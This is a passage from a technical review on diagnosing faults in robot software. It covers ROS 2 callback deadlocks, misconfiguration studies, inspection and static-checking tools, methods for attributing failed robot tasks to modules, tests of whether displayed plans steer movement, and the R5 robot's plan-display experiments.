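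In the demonstration's logs, the service node records the request and the word "responding" about two milliseconds after the client sends the request. The client records nothing more for 25 seconds, until the operator shuts it down. The timer doesn't fire again, because its callback hasn't finished.

Suppose the hallway robot's task planner sends navigation a request to clear the obstacle map and waits for the reply in this way. Navigation clears the map and sends a reply, but the robot stays still permanently. An engineer who reads navigation's log will see that it handled the request correctly.

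Putting the timer and the client in separate groups fixes the deadlock and takes two lines of code. Using an executor that can run several callbacks at once does not help as long as both callbacks are in the same group, and neither does moving both into a new group of the same type. Unlike the map crash, this deadlock occurs every time the node makes the call.

### A cancel request that kept a robot moving

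The most alarming case in the study by Chen and colleagues is a Nav2 report from 2019. A user pressed "cancel" while the robot was driving. The request crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving even after it hit an obstacle.

Driving to a goal is an action in ROS, so after a cancel request the server should stop the robot and report that it has cancelled the goal. But a crashed module sends no more speed commands, including the one to stop, so the robot drives on if its motors keep to the last speed they received. Chen and colleagues describe a second Nav2 bug with this mechanism, in which an unhandled error left the robot stuck at its last speed command. The cancel request probably had the same effect.

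The request arrived and crashed the module, but to the user the button seems not to work. Pressing it again would do nothing because no module is left to receive the request. A motor controller that stops the wheels after half a second without a command would have limited the damage, even if nobody knew why the module crashed.

*188 bugs later*, a 2019 talk at ROSCon, the annual ROS developers' conference, already included software that ignores a stop instruction in its catalogue of bug types. Similar behaviour can have other causes. In a forum question titled *RegulatedPurePursuitController detected a collision ahead but robot doesn't stop*, a team describes a robot that marked an obstacle on its map, cut its planned path short in front of the obstacle, and then drove into it at constant speed. In such a case, a developer can first check the topic that carries the speed commands. If zeros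 are arriving there, the fault is in the motors or their driver. If an old speed keeps arriving, or nothing does, the fault is further upstream.

### Mistakes in putting a robot together

The bugs in these ten projects were mistakes in shared packages, which the packages' maintainers repaired. Many more people build robots from such packages, and their mistakes in connecting or configuring the packages tend to show up on forums. Canelas and colleagues collected all 67,189 questions that developers posted to ROS Answers between 2011 and November 2022. They kept those with an accepted answer that mentioned ROS concepts or software architecture, and removed questions about build errors because the error message usually makes the cause easy to find. From the remaining 13,740, they drew questions at random, kept the ones about failed attempts to configure something, and stopped at 228, when new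 questions no longer changed their categories.

The resulting list has 12 categories and 50 sub-categories of misconfiguration. One of the 12 is a residual group that includes missing documentation and plain bugs, which Canelas and colleagues do not count as misconfigurations. The list includes mismatched names, units, reference frames and queue lengths, as well as several mistakes specific to physical machines. A developer may enter the wrong wheel radius, so that the robot miscalculates how far it has driven. Settings that worked in simulation may be wrong for the real robot, and settings for the inside of a warehouse may be wrong in the yard, where the light and the grip of the ground differ. In one case, a developer left out a prefix, and the software put several robots into a single shared description of where everything was.

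These questions show what kinds of mistake exist, but not how common they are on robots in use. People post to a forum when they are stuck, so mistakes that take five minutes to fix rarely appear, and companies may prefer not to describe their problems in public. Only 37 of the 228 questions named a version of ROS, and Canelas and colleagues expected most to concern ROS 1, the older generation. They argue that the two generations are similar enough for the categories to apply to both. That seems right for names and units, but less so for timing, since ROS 2 has a different communication layer with many more settings.

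Canelas and colleagues also looked for existing techniques to detect each kind of mistake. They searched 18,729 papers published in major software and robotics venues between 2018 and 2022 and found 18 techniques, which together addressed 23 of the 50 sub-categories. None covered timing, the files that start a robot's nodes, or the choice of the wrong node for a job.

The count overstates coverage because it treats a sub-category as addressed even if the only technique for it works on, say, swarms of drones. It also understates coverage because it leaves out general-purpose testing. Canelas and colleagues excluded this because, with the right set-up and inputs, general-purpose tools could in theory identify any misconfiguration, though the paper adds that this is seldom practical.

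The figure of 27 is also becoming outdated. *ROSInfer*, from 2024, works out from the source code how each module moves between states. This can expose a module that waits for a start message no other module will send, and Canelas and colleagues credit it with covering some timing faults. *Dependency Chain Analysis of ROS 2 DDS QoS Policies* (Lee, Kang and Park, 2025) examines communication settings new in ROS 2. If a subscriber requires guaranteed delivery and the publisher doesn't offer it, ROS 2 won't connect them, even if their topic names match. The paper's program checks a robot's settings against 41 rules before the robot starts.

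### What each inspection tool can reveal

Take an engineer who doesn't yet know whether the motionless robot has a naming mismatch or a deadlock. Four kinds of tool are available, and they differ in which of the two faults they expose:

| Tool | Naming mismatch | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Graph viewer | Two topics, each missing one end | Nothing unusual |
| Message recording | Readings on one topic, none on the other | The moment the node went silent |
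| Execution tracing | Messages that trigger no callback | A callback that starts and never ends |
| Static wiring checker | The unmatched names, before the robot starts | Nothing |

A graph viewer draws the nodes of a running robot and the topics that connect them. Chen and colleagues recommend checking this drawing in rqt, the standard ROS toolkit for the purpose, after every change to the connections. This works very well for finding naming mismatches, provided that the engineer knows what the drawing should look like. A topic connected at only one end isn't necessarily a fault, because many nodes publish data that no other node uses. Large systems also produce large drawings. Autoware, an open-source package for self-driving cars, had 209 nodes when Timperley, Dürschmid and colleagues analysed it in *ROSDiscover*.

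The deadlock does not change the drawing, because the stuck node is still running and keeps all its connections. The same is true of a node that a developer forgot to register with the executor. The viewer would draw an arrow from the laser to that node, and messages would arrive, but no code would process them. The drawing shows which nodes could exchange data, but an engineer can easily assume that they are doing so.

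Message recordings fill part of this gap. The program rosbag stores the messages on chosen topics with the time of each, so unlike with a viewer, nobody has to be watching when the robot stops. However, the topics must be chosen beforehand. If an engineer records only `/robot0/scan` but the laser publishes on a different topic, the recording will be empty, and the engineer may well conclude that the laser is broken and replace it.

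For the deadlock, a recording narrows down when and where the fault occurred. It might show, for example, that the task planner sent its last message at 14:02:07 while every other node carried on. But it doesn't show whether the planner was stuck or had nothing to send, and a recording of topics won't include the service call that caused the problem. Recording everything wouldn't fully solve the problem either. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes a "robotic black box", a separate component that monitors a robot's data traffic and stores it in a searchable form, but warns that badly built logging and filtering can add noise to the data and make them less reliable.

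Execution tracing records what happens inside the nodes. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes the main tool, ros2_tracing, which adds an entry to a trace whenever a node publishes a message, a callback runs, or the executor changes state. Tracing is the most useful of the four for diagnosing the deadlock. The trace should contain the start of the timer's callback with no matching end, and nothing from that callback group afterwards. To understand the cause, the engineer still has to know that callback groups exist. Tracing would also expose the naming mismatch, but only to someone who checked thousands of entries for missing ones, and the graph viewer shows the same problem immediately.

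The developers of ros2_tracing worked hard to keep its overhead low, and they measured how much it lengthens the time between sending a message and receiving it. This matters because extra delay can make a timing fault disappear, just as added log statements can.

These tools don't help much with the cancel request, where the problem is what the robot does after the crash. The better approach is a monitor that runs alongside the robot and compares its messages with a rule, such as "after a cancel request, the speed must reach zero within one second". *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) brings this kind of monitoring to ROS 2 actions, the interface that carries cancel requests, and covers enforcing the rules as well as checking them. Once somebody has written the rule, the monitor could detect within a second that the robot had failed to stop, even after a crash that nobody had foreseen, though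 it would not explain the crash.

### Finding the fault before the robot moves

A static checker reads the source code and configuration files without running the robot. ROSDiscover, a static checker by Timperley and colleagues, reconstructs which nodes will publish and subscribe to which topics and reports publishers and subscribers that don't match. It would catch the Robucar mismatch during development.

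The tool is weakest on names that the software puts together only when it starts. In five real systems, it fully worked out 87% of the 1,306 places where the code sets up or uses a connection. That leaves about 165 places where a mismatch could go unnoticed. The developer of *ROS 2 Inspector*, a newer viewer for unlaunched code, also says that plugins and names assigned at start-up require evidence from the running system. Chen and colleagues add that ROSDiscover can't detect wiring errors that leave no name unmatched. If the laser node published on a topic that some other node happened to read, ROSDiscover would find no error, but the robot still couldn't use its laser data.

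Wiring checkers can't detect the deadlock because the wiring is correct, but a static checker with different rules should be able to. According to the ROS 2 documentation, a callback that makes a call and waits for the result will always deadlock if it shares a one-at-a-time group with the client that makes the call. Both the wait and the shared group are usually visible in the source code. The closest existing tool is *ROSCallBaX*, which looks for inconsistencies in how developers set up callbacks, including in robots that combine modules from different versions of ROS.

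A more ambitious idea is to make developers write down what each module assumes. *ROSpec* (Canelas, 2025) presents a language in which a module's developer states how others must configure and connect it, and a program checks that they have. Canelas used it to describe a warehouse robot with 18 components and wrote partial descriptions for the modules in 182 misconfiguration questions from a forum. This shows that the language can express real mistakes, but not whether busy developers would write the descriptions.

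In *ECM Contracts*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how many known faults such descriptions would catch. Their "contract" for a module lists its data format, timing, required hardware and permissions, behavior after a failure, and compatible versions of other modules. They reconstructed contracts for modules involved in documented bugs, using only what the modules' developers had published, and ran a checker they had finalized beforehand. It predicted 10 of 32 integration bugs (31%) in the ROBUST collection and 10 of 16 (63%) in a second set from ROS 2. The best simpler check, which compared data formats and communication settings, caught at most 19% of either set. The contract checker also raised no false alarms on combinations that work.

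Researchers who know about a bug may write a contract that happens to expose it, so Qin and colleagues had people who had not seen the bug descriptions repeat the work from the published interfaces. The repeat confirmed most of the successes but led the researchers to downgrade three cases. The contracts worked best where two modules claimed the same piece of hardware, and where a new version had renamed something that another module relied on. They added little for timing problems beyond the checks that ROS 2 already makes when it connects two nodes. Across both sets, the checker missed 28 of the 48 bugs, which an engineer would have first encountered on a running robot.

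## Tracing a failed task to one module

Some faults get past every check and first appear when a robot fails at its task. The investigator then has a recording of the run and needs to find out which module to repair. Researchers call this failure attribution, and they mostly do it in one of three ways. They can go through the modules in order and blame the first one whose output the next module can't use. They can also correct one module's output and rerun the task to see whether it succeeds, or have people watch the recordings and label each failure. These methods can give different answers for the same failed run.

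### The first unusable output

*NovaPlan* (Fu, Nan et al., 2026) diagnoses failures by checking each module in sequence, in a robot that handles objects without task-specific training. A vision-language model chooses the next step, and a video generator produces several short clips of a human hand performing it. The software picks a plausible clip, estimates the distance to everything in it, tracks the object's movement in three dimensions, and turns that movement into a path for the gripper. If the distance estimates are distorted and the tracker then produces a useless path, *NovaPlan* attributes the failure to depth estimation, the first module whose output the next one couldn't use.

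The robot made 30 attempts at three tasks: stacking blocks, sorting blocks by colour, and searching drawers for a hidden object. Object tracking had the highest failure rate, at 20.0%, followed by depth estimation at 12.9%. Choosing the clip and checking whether a step had worked each failed 1.2% of the time. Fu and colleagues conclude that the weak point is measuring positions and distances, and that the planner is fairly reliable.

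These rates measure how often individual robot actions failed, not each module's share of failed tasks. The tracking and depth rates are consistent with 17 and 11 failures in 85 actions, yet only 7 of the 30 attempts failed. The robot apparently recovered from most of the errors, for example by following the hand in the clip when it couldn't track the object. A separate experiment supports blaming tracking. When the researchers disabled the switch to following the hand, the success rate fell from 76.7% to 46.7%.

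This method's big advantage is that it needs only a recording, but the result depends on how the investigator defines a module's output. The video generator had a failure rate of zero on these tasks, partly because it counted as failing only if every clip in a set was physically impossible. In a separate assembly task with irregular parts, only 33 of 104 individual clips were physically possible. A set can therefore contain mostly bad clips and still pass, as long as the next module finds a good one.

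A module that rarely fails can still be important. The module that picks the clip normally receives a picture of how the object moves. Without that picture, its share of correct picks fell from 98.8% to 42.4%.

### Correcting one output and running the task again

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, automate the second approach in a tool named CanTest. (This is a different group from the one that studied ROS bugs.) They tested three navigation agents, which are programs that steer a simulated robot through a building according to a written instruction. CanTest divides each agent into perception, memory, planning and decision, where "decision" means picking the next movement. It then works as follows:

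1. Run the task until it fails, and compare each part's output at each step with the output it should have produced.
2. Go back to one wrong output, replace it with the right one, and let the agent continue from there.
3. If the task now succeeds, count that error as a cause of the failure.
4. Repeat this for every other wrong output, and blame the earliest cause.

If $\delta(C,t)$ is 1 when correcting part $C$ at time $t$ turns the failed run into a success, and 0 otherwise, the blame goes to

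$$(C^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(C,t)\,:\,\delta(C,t)=1} t$$

The method needs a source of correct answers. For planning, CanTest uses an expert program that has the complete map. For perception, it uses a separate image-labelling model, which can itself be wrong. A decision counts as correct if it follows the agent's own plan, so errors in the plan don't count against the module that carries it out.

When the researchers replaced the outputs of the modules identified as faulty with the expected ones, between 81.3% and 96.7% of the failed runs succeeded. Decision errors were the easiest to repair. One might have expected 100%, since CanTest identifies an error as the cause only if correcting it made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors in perception, memory and planning are harder to repair because they spread to later steps. Another possible reason is that some reruns came out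 differently the second time.

CanTest's counts also don't show which part fails most in normal use, because the tool generates its own test instructions and steers testing towards the parts with the fewest failures so far.

### Two verdicts on the same hallway

Suppose localisation places the hallway robot inside a wall. Navigation can't compute a route from that position, so the position is the first unusable output. If an engineer substitutes the robot's true position and repeats the trip, the robot fetches the cup. An engineer using either method would therefore trace the failure to localisation.

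Suppose localisation is off by only 15 centimetres and places the robot too close to the far wall. A laundry basket stands 70 centimetres from that wall, and the robot needs 60 centimetres to pass. Because of the localisation error, the robot's map also shows the basket 15 centimetres too close to the wall. The gap on the map is therefore 55 centimetres wide, and navigation reports that there is no route.

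An engineer looking for the first unusable output would probably blame navigation, because the position looked normal, navigation accepted it, and the missing route was the first output that stopped the next module. However, correcting the position makes the gap wide enough again, and the trip succeeds. Giving the robot a hand-drawn route through the gap might also work, in which case both errors count as causes and localisation gets the blame because its error came first. A position 15 centimetres off is arguably unusable in this hallway too, but an engineer would only know that after working out what went wrong.

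In a third case, localisation places the robot inside a wall, so it has no route. Its arm has also failed to fold, and the robot is not allowed to drive with its arm out. It cannot drive until both faults are fixed.

| What went wrong | First unusable output | Correct one output and rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Position inside a wall | Localisation | Localisation |
| Position 15 cm off, beside a basket | Navigation | Localisation |
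| Position inside a wall, and arm out | Whichever failed first | No module |

Correcting a module's output is a better test of cause than the first-unusable rule, because it shows whether the task would have succeeded with the right output. The rule only identifies where the problem became visible, which can be several modules downstream of the fault. That may still be a good place to start looking.

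### Reruns that succeed by luck

A rerun with a correction is informative only if the robot would have failed again without it. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 390 failed attempts by three VLAs at simulated tabletop tasks. They repeated each attempt from the same starting position without any correction, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance element in the model's movements. Of these repeats, 28.2% succeeded.

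For a robot like that, correcting outputs one at a time could easily produce a false cause. Suppose a failed run contains three harmless errors, and each rerun has a 28% chance of succeeding whatever the engineer corrects. The probability that at least one of the harmless errors looks like the cause is

$$1 - 0.72^3 \approx 0.63$$

An engineer can avoid this by keeping the random seed fixed, or by repeating the run several times with and without the correction and comparing success rates. Both are much easier in simulation than in a real home.

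### People who label recordings

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, used human reviewers to explain failures. Their simulated household robot has a planner that issues short instructions and a vision-language-action model (VLA) that carries them out. The VLA succeeded on 80% of single skills, such as picking up one object, but the whole system succeeded in 19 of 100 episodes on tasks that combined several skills with driving between work areas.

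The reviewers had the video, the planner's history, and the simulator's record of every object's position. Three runs of an AI coding agent first proposed where each episode went wrong, and the reviewers checked these proposals. They ignored errors the robot later recovered from and blamed the earliest remaining error that prevented success. For example, if the robot never picked up a cup, a later failure to put it down counted as a grasping failure.

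They attributed 21.0% of the failures to planning, 25.9% to navigation and where the robot parked, and 53.1% to handling objects. In a check on 30 of the failures, three reviewers independently chose the same broad category in 26 cases. A second check used eleven detailed categories and another 30 failures, from several versions of the system. The reviewers didn't know which version they were watching. All three agreed in 24 cases, and the majority matched the original label in 27.

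That is good agreement, but it mainly shows that people can apply the rule consistently. If the earliest unresolved error is the wrong thing to blame, the reviewers will agree on the wrong labels. A better test of the labels is whether fixing the problems they identify reduces failures. Wang and colleagues left the VLA unchanged and added aids for the problems they had found, such as a check that the robot had parked within reach of the object. Success rose from 19% to 47%, and from 18% to 49% on new scenes. Failures from a poor approach or parking position fell from 11 to 1, and those from misaligned or empty grasps fell from 10 to 3.

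However, the share of failures with a given label doesn't predict how much a repair will raise the success rate. Navigation and parking accounted for 21 of the original failures, but adding the aids for them raised success by 11 percentage points, from 29% to 40%. The label records only the first obstacle that the robot didn't overcome, and the robot may fail at a later one once the first is fixed. Some of the robots that now parked correctly presumably went on to drop the object.

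### Labels for robots without modules

A single VLA has no separate modules to which a failure can be traced, so some researchers label the stage of the task at which it failed. *PACE-Bench* (Ta and Le, 2026) does this automatically, using simulator data to find the first required stage that never happened. A typical task requires the robot to approach, touch, grasp, hold, release and place an object. Ta and Le compared three VLAs on the same 380 episodes.

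| Model | Failed episodes | Failed to approach or touch | Failed to grasp | Failed to place | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 (20.0%) |
| UniVLA | 35 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 9 (25.7%) |
| OpenVLA | 110 | 32 | 24 | 33 | 16 (14.5%) |

The few remaining failures involved holding or releasing the object. OpenVLA often fails before touching anything, while the two better models mostly fail later. This difference helps a developer decide which training data to collect next. The unclassified failures include episodes in which the robot completed every required stage but still failed the task. For the strongest model, two of ten failures is also too few to conclude much from.

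Ta and Le describe their labels as "behavioral rather than causal" and haven't yet compared them with human judgements. A robot that successfully picks up a knife when asked for a peeler never approaches the peeler, so it could get the same label as a robot that misses the peeler because its arm is inaccurate, even though a developer would repair the two robots differently.

*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases. The study examined 193 of 893 failed runs by Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a VLA for household tasks, and weighted the results to represent all 893. The robot made a wrong decision in an estimated 43% of the failed runs. It chose the wrong target in 24% and lost track of the order or progress of the task in 19%. In one run, it had to put two pieces of broccoli in a pot and then stir, but it began stirring after the first piece. In another 53%, the robot failed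 at physical execution. The rest mostly ran out of time while still making progress.

This percentage can't be compared directly with the much lower 21% that Wang and colleagues found for planning on the same benchmark, RoboCasa365. Their robot had a separate planner, they looked only at tasks that involve driving around, and they used different categories.

If wrong decisions cause many of the failures, a better decision-maker should prevent some of them. Shen and colleagues built RoboHarness-Zero, in which a vision-language model watches the robot, rewords the instruction when the robot stalls or goes for the wrong object, and briefly takes control if that doesn't help. With GPT-6 Astra as the supervisor, success rose from 57.5% to 70.5% over 200 scenes. The supervised robot succeeded in 37 scenes where the VLA alone had failed, but failed in 11 that the VLA had completed without help.

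Only some of the 37 rescues are evidence about decisions. In ten, the supervisor neither changed the instruction nor moved the robot directly, and a control run that repeated the original instruction every eight seconds succeeded in nine of those ten. In another 23, the robot stalled on a step, the supervisor intervened, and the robot then completed that step. Rewording the instruction alone was enough in 12 of these. In the other 11, the supervisor moved the robot directly, so the rescue may have corrected a decision, a movement or both. The results support the view that wrong decisions matter, but they don't confirm the figure of 43%.

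### Whether the displayed plan controls the movement

Tracing a failure this way assumes that a module's output affects what happens next. But a movement model can act without using the planner's output, and in that case a sensible plan doesn't show that the movement model is at fault.

*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* tested this directly by adapting π0.5 so that a planner writes a series of waypoints. Each waypoint gives a target position for the arm, the state of the gripper, and the number of steps to take. A second model, which also receives the camera images and the instruction, turns each waypoint into movement.

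They erased the target by replacing it with the arm's current position, and kept the images, the instruction and everything else the same. The movement model starts from random noise, so its output varies a little even when its inputs don't. The researchers used this variation as a yardstick:

$$S = \frac{\text{typical change in movement after erasing the target}}{\text{typical change in movement after redrawing the noise}}$$

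Over 64 segments of movement, $S$ was 0.6%, so erasing the target changed the movement far less than chance did. The model responded more to its other inputs. Swapping the main camera image changed the movement by 281% of the yardstick, swapping the instruction by 158%, and adding four steps to the duration by 19%. The timing in the plan therefore affected the movement, but the destination had almost no effect.

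A small change in movement could still matter over a long task, so the researchers also erased every target during 500 complete attempts. The robot succeeded 91.0% of the time both with the real plan and without the targets. Someone watching the waypoints on a screen would have seen a plausible plan and a robot that seemed to follow it, because the plan and the robot's movements both came from the same images and instruction.

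The movement model could ignore the target because each situation in its training data came with only one target. Feeding the target into every layer of the model, the obvious fix, failed badly. In the training data, the distance from the current position to the target is roughly the sum of the movements the model has to produce, so the model learned to rely on the target and largely stopped using the camera. Normalized goal modulation worked. It feeds in the target only during the early, rough stage of generating a movement. During training, it also adds noise to the target and leaves it out 15% of the time, so the model still has to use the images.

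| Version | Effect of erasing the target ($S$) | Response to the camera, compared with the original | Success with the plan | Success lost without the targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0 points |
| Target fed in directly | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 points |
| Normalized goal modulation | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

$S$ isn't enough on its own, because the robot with the failed repair followed the plan very closely but was nearly useless. Even with the repair that worked, the robot still succeeded on most tasks after the researchers erased the targets, so the plan is only one influence on its movement.

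The finding comes from one architecture, which the researchers built for the purpose, and they trained each version once. Other planners may well have more influence. But the test is simple. Before displaying a plan, a developer could erase or change it and see whether the robot does anything different.

It also affects which attribution method to trust. If the original version fails after its planner produces an absurd target, the planner gets the blame because its output looks like the first unusable one, even though the robot would have moved the same way with a perfect target. Correcting the target and rerunning the task would show this, because the robot would fail again.

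Written instructions have a similar problem. Park and colleagues had a vision-language model watch each failed attempt and write a correction, such as where to grasp the object. When they checked 50 corrections by hand, 44 matched what had really gone wrong. They also had the model write an inverted version of each correction, with the directions and other advice reversed. The three general-purpose VLAs then succeeded in 12.8% of the repeated attempts with the real correction and 11.8% with the inverted one. Both results were worse than the 28.2% for a plain retry. (That gap is harder to interpret, since only the plain retry used a new random seed.)

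These models respond to instructions, but mostly to the part that names the task. After Park and colleagues retrained models on descriptions of each segment of movement, the robots moved in the direction that the correction specified about 84% of the time, up from 53% (chance is 50%), but their success rates didn't consistently improve. Even naming the object doesn't always work. In one of the runs by Shen and colleagues, the supervisor's instruction was to put the green-handled peeler on the cutting board, but the robot delivered a knife, so a log of the instructions would have been misleading about what happened.

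### A correct diagnosis that doesn't reach the answer

An engineer could also show the recording to a vision-language model and ask what went wrong. *Which Hand Was Late?* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) tested how far such an answer reflects the information inside the model. In the paper's simulation, one robot arm turns a key while the other pushes a door. The key springs back on release, so the door opens only if the arms act at the same time and the push is strong enough. If one arm is late, the attempt fails even though each arm's own movement was good.

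They showed Qwen3-VL 8B, an open vision-language model, two camera images from each attempt and asked whether a particular hand was late. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to find the same information in the model's internal state. The score is the probability of ranking an attempt with a late hand above one where the push was too weak, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Which hand was late | Probe on the internal state | Model's answer, median of three wordings | Model's answer, worst and best wording |
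|---|---|---|---|
| The hand with the key | 0.987 | 0.497 | 0.468 to 0.976 |
| The hand that pushes | 0.984 | 0.604 | 0.368 to 0.973 |

The model's internal state distinguished the cases almost perfectly, but its typical answer about the key hand was no better than chance. One wording of the question worked very well and another did not work at all, and an engineer with a single failed run could not notice this difference. Showing the model a successful attempt first raised the median scores to 0.971 and 0.793.

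Bonin and colleagues trained the probe on attempts with known causes, which gave it an advantage. Its success shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. The near-perfect scores may also depend on the simulation's fixed schedule. When the arms started at random times, probes on the arms' positions, their commands and the camera images scored at most 0.65. Still, a wrong diagnosis from a vision-language model doesn't necessarily mean the images lacked the answer.

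### Failures with two causes

The same study has the clearest evidence on failures with more than one cause. In 119 of its attempts, one hand was late and the push was also too weak. The simulation repeats every attempt exactly, so Bonin and colleagues could change one condition at a time. Correcting the timing alone opened the door in 3 of the 119 attempts, lowering the required force alone opened it in none, and doing both opened it in all 119.

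A method that corrects one output at a time would therefore find no cause for 116 of these failures, as with the hallway robot whose position was wrong and whose arm was out. It could test pairs of corrections, but the number of reruns grows quickly. Twenty wrong outputs need 20 reruns when corrected one at a time and another 190 when corrected in pairs. The other methods always produce a single label, which is worse in a way, because the engineer repairs one fault, sees the robot fail again, and may conclude that the diagnosis was wrong.

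Sometimes the second cause isn't in the recording. When the key hand was late, the pushing arm made the same movement with the same force every time, and whether that force was enough depended on a property of the lock that no sensor measured. Bonin and colleagues calculated that even the best possible reading of the sensors would do no better than chance at telling whether the force was enough. An engineer can find out only by correcting the timing and trying again.

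This suggests trying the most likely repair first, then adding the other if the robot still fails. Of the 386 attempts with a timing problem, a weak push or both, a strategy that assumed a single cause repaired 211 within two tries. A strategy that tried the most likely repair first, then both together, repaired 297, as many as a strategy that was given the true cause from the start.

### Faults outside the categories

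An attribution method can only assign a failure to a category on its list. Wang and colleagues placed all 81 failures under planning, navigation or handling, and CanTest's list has four parts. Neither list includes a misspelt topic name, two callbacks that wait for each other, or an overloaded computer. If a deadlock stopped the hallway robot's task planner, a reviewer with a video and three categories would probably choose "planning". That label would identify the right module, but the engineer would then check the planning algorithm, when the fault is in two lines of code that set up the planner's callbacks.

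A large unclassified group, like the one in PACE-Bench, is at least a sign that the list of failure categories is incomplete. A study that labels every failure may have no way to record uncertainty.

### Runs that nobody can repeat

Of the attribution studies here, only the one by Fu and colleagues traced failures on a physical robot, and its rule doesn't require rerunning the task. Bonin and colleagues replayed all 758 of their attempts in simulation and got identical results each time. CanTest also works in simulation, and its developers expect moving it to physical robots to take considerable extra work. The reviewers in the household study relied on the simulator's record of where every object was.

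An engineer can't exactly repeat a failed run in a real hallway, because the child who was standing around the corner has left, the battery is lower and somebody has moved the basket. The engineer can still feed the recorded laser readings into a corrected localisation module and check whether it now gives the right position. But once the corrected robot would have driven somewhere else, the recording no longer contains what its sensors would have picked up, so the engineer can't tell from it whether the robot would have fetched the cup.

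The last step is to make the repair and count failures over many new trips. Suppose localisation stops the robot on one trip in fifty. If the repair did nothing, the probability of $n$ trips in a row without such a stop is $0.98^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 149$.

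## Live displays of a robot's decisions

A live display shows which step the robot's software has selected while the robot is still moving or standing in the hallway. Failure attribution starts after a task has failed, but with a live display a person could in principle see why the robot stopped before anyone studies a recording. The best-tested displays come from the University of Bath group that built R5, the small tracked robot with a prioritised reactive plan. The group also wrote the planner that runs the plan and a program that draws it on a screen.

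### How the plan reaches the screen

The planner is called Instinct, and Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson (2019) describe its plans as trees. The drives are at the top. The level below contains competences, which pick the next step according to priorities and conditions, and action patterns, which run a fixed sequence of steps. Single actions, such as turning by a set angle, are at the bottom. The planner goes through the tree several times a second and gives control to the highest-priority drive whose release conditions are met. Only one drive can be active in each cycle.

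As Instinct runs, it reports on every element of the plan through six callbacks, which cover an element's execution, success, failure, error, progress and sensor checks. If R5 jammed against a table leg, for example, the planner would check the motor current, find it too high and release the drive that protects the motors. That drive would start an action pattern that stops the robot, signals for help and waits. Each step would produce at least one report, and the wait would produce repeated "in progress" reports until it ended.

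R5 stamps each of these reports with the elapsed time in milliseconds and sends it as text over Wi-Fi to a server. The display program, ABOD3, reads the same plan and draws it. An element flashes when the planner calls it, and glows more brightly the more often the planner has called it recently (Theodorou, 2017, *ABOD3*). It then dims over an interval the user sets, so the screen shows recent calls as well as current ones. Users can hide any branch of the tree. ABOD3 can also replay a stored log in step with a video of the robot.

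R5's job is to search a space for people, as a robot might after a building collapse. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, list its six drives from the highest priority to the lowest:

| Drive | When the planner releases it | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | R5 is near an obstacle and isn't busy confirming a person; the priority starts low and rises over time | Shuts down for a fixed interval |
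| Protect motors | The motors draw too much current | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving so look | R5 is moving but its head isn't scanning | Starts scanning for obstacles |
| Detect human | R5 has travelled some way since it last confirmed a person, something is close ahead, and its heat sensor responds | Moves about and shows coloured lights |
| Emergency avoid | Infrared sensors at its corners pick up a nearby obstacle | Backs up and turns towards the clearer side |
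| Roam | R5 isn't sleeping | Drives around, steering away from obstacles |

Some of this would be hard to guess from watching the robot. For example, the coloured lights are meant to make a person move around in front of it, because movement keeps the heat sensor active, which confirms that someone is there.

### What onlookers understood

Wortham and colleagues ran two experiments with people who had received no explanation of the robot or the display. In the first, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen while a researcher interacted with it, and 23 of them also saw ABOD3's drawing of the plan in the video. The researchers matched the two groups, mainly on gender and the number of programmers.

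The second experiment took place at a science centre in Bristol, where 55 adult visitors watched R5 itself for at least three minutes and then filled in a questionnaire. A large monitor stood at the front of the pen. Over three days, the researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others.

Participants described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. One researcher gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for accuracy, for a maximum of 6.

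| | Video only (22) | Video and display (23) | Robot only (28) | Robot and display (27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Reported understanding its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Thought it was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Intelligence, from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The gain in understanding is large, about 0.9 standard deviations in each experiment, and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0065 for the video and 0.0013 beside the robot). In Bristol, the people with the display were eight years younger on average, and more of them had a science or engineering degree (9 against 5). But the matched groups in the video study showed almost the same gain, so these differences probably don't explain it. Scores also varied more with the display than without it, which suggests that the display helped some people a lot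 and others very little.

The scoring is weaker than the statistics. The researcher who marked the answers didn't know which group they came from, although words copied from the screen could have given this away. Only one person marked them, so it is unknown whether another marker would have given the same points. The names of the drives were legible, so a viewer who read that R5 was detecting a human already had much of the answer to what it was doing. Displays can usefully provide this information, but reading it doesn't show that the viewer could predict the robot's next move.

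The most relevant question for someone facing a motionless robot was why it stopped every so often. The researchers meant the long pauses when R5 sleeps to save battery, but some viewers thought they meant the short stops before it scans its surroundings, and the researchers dropped the question from the video scores. The screen highlighted the sleep drive during every long pause, yet only one of the 23 people with the display gave it as the reason.

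The researchers then reworded the question for the visitors in Bristol to specify the stops when all the lights go out. Six of the 55 answered correctly. Even if all six had the display, they were fewer than one in four of the people who could see it. The paper counts this fourth answer in the second experiment but still gives the maximum score as 6, so the two sets of scores may not be exactly comparable. Some visitors may not have seen R5 sleep, but the result is still discouraging for the hallway robot, because most people didn't use the correct explanation on the screen next to R5.

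Many people who saw the display still badly misunderstood the robot, including some with science or engineering degrees. One participant with such a degree thought R5 was mapping the area in three dimensions and might then throw something into a bucket. Another thought it was looking for certain colours. People seem to have based their explanations on the objects in the pen and what they already knew about robots. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Of the video viewers without the display, 68% reported that they understood the robot's objective, but their average score was under 2 out of 6.

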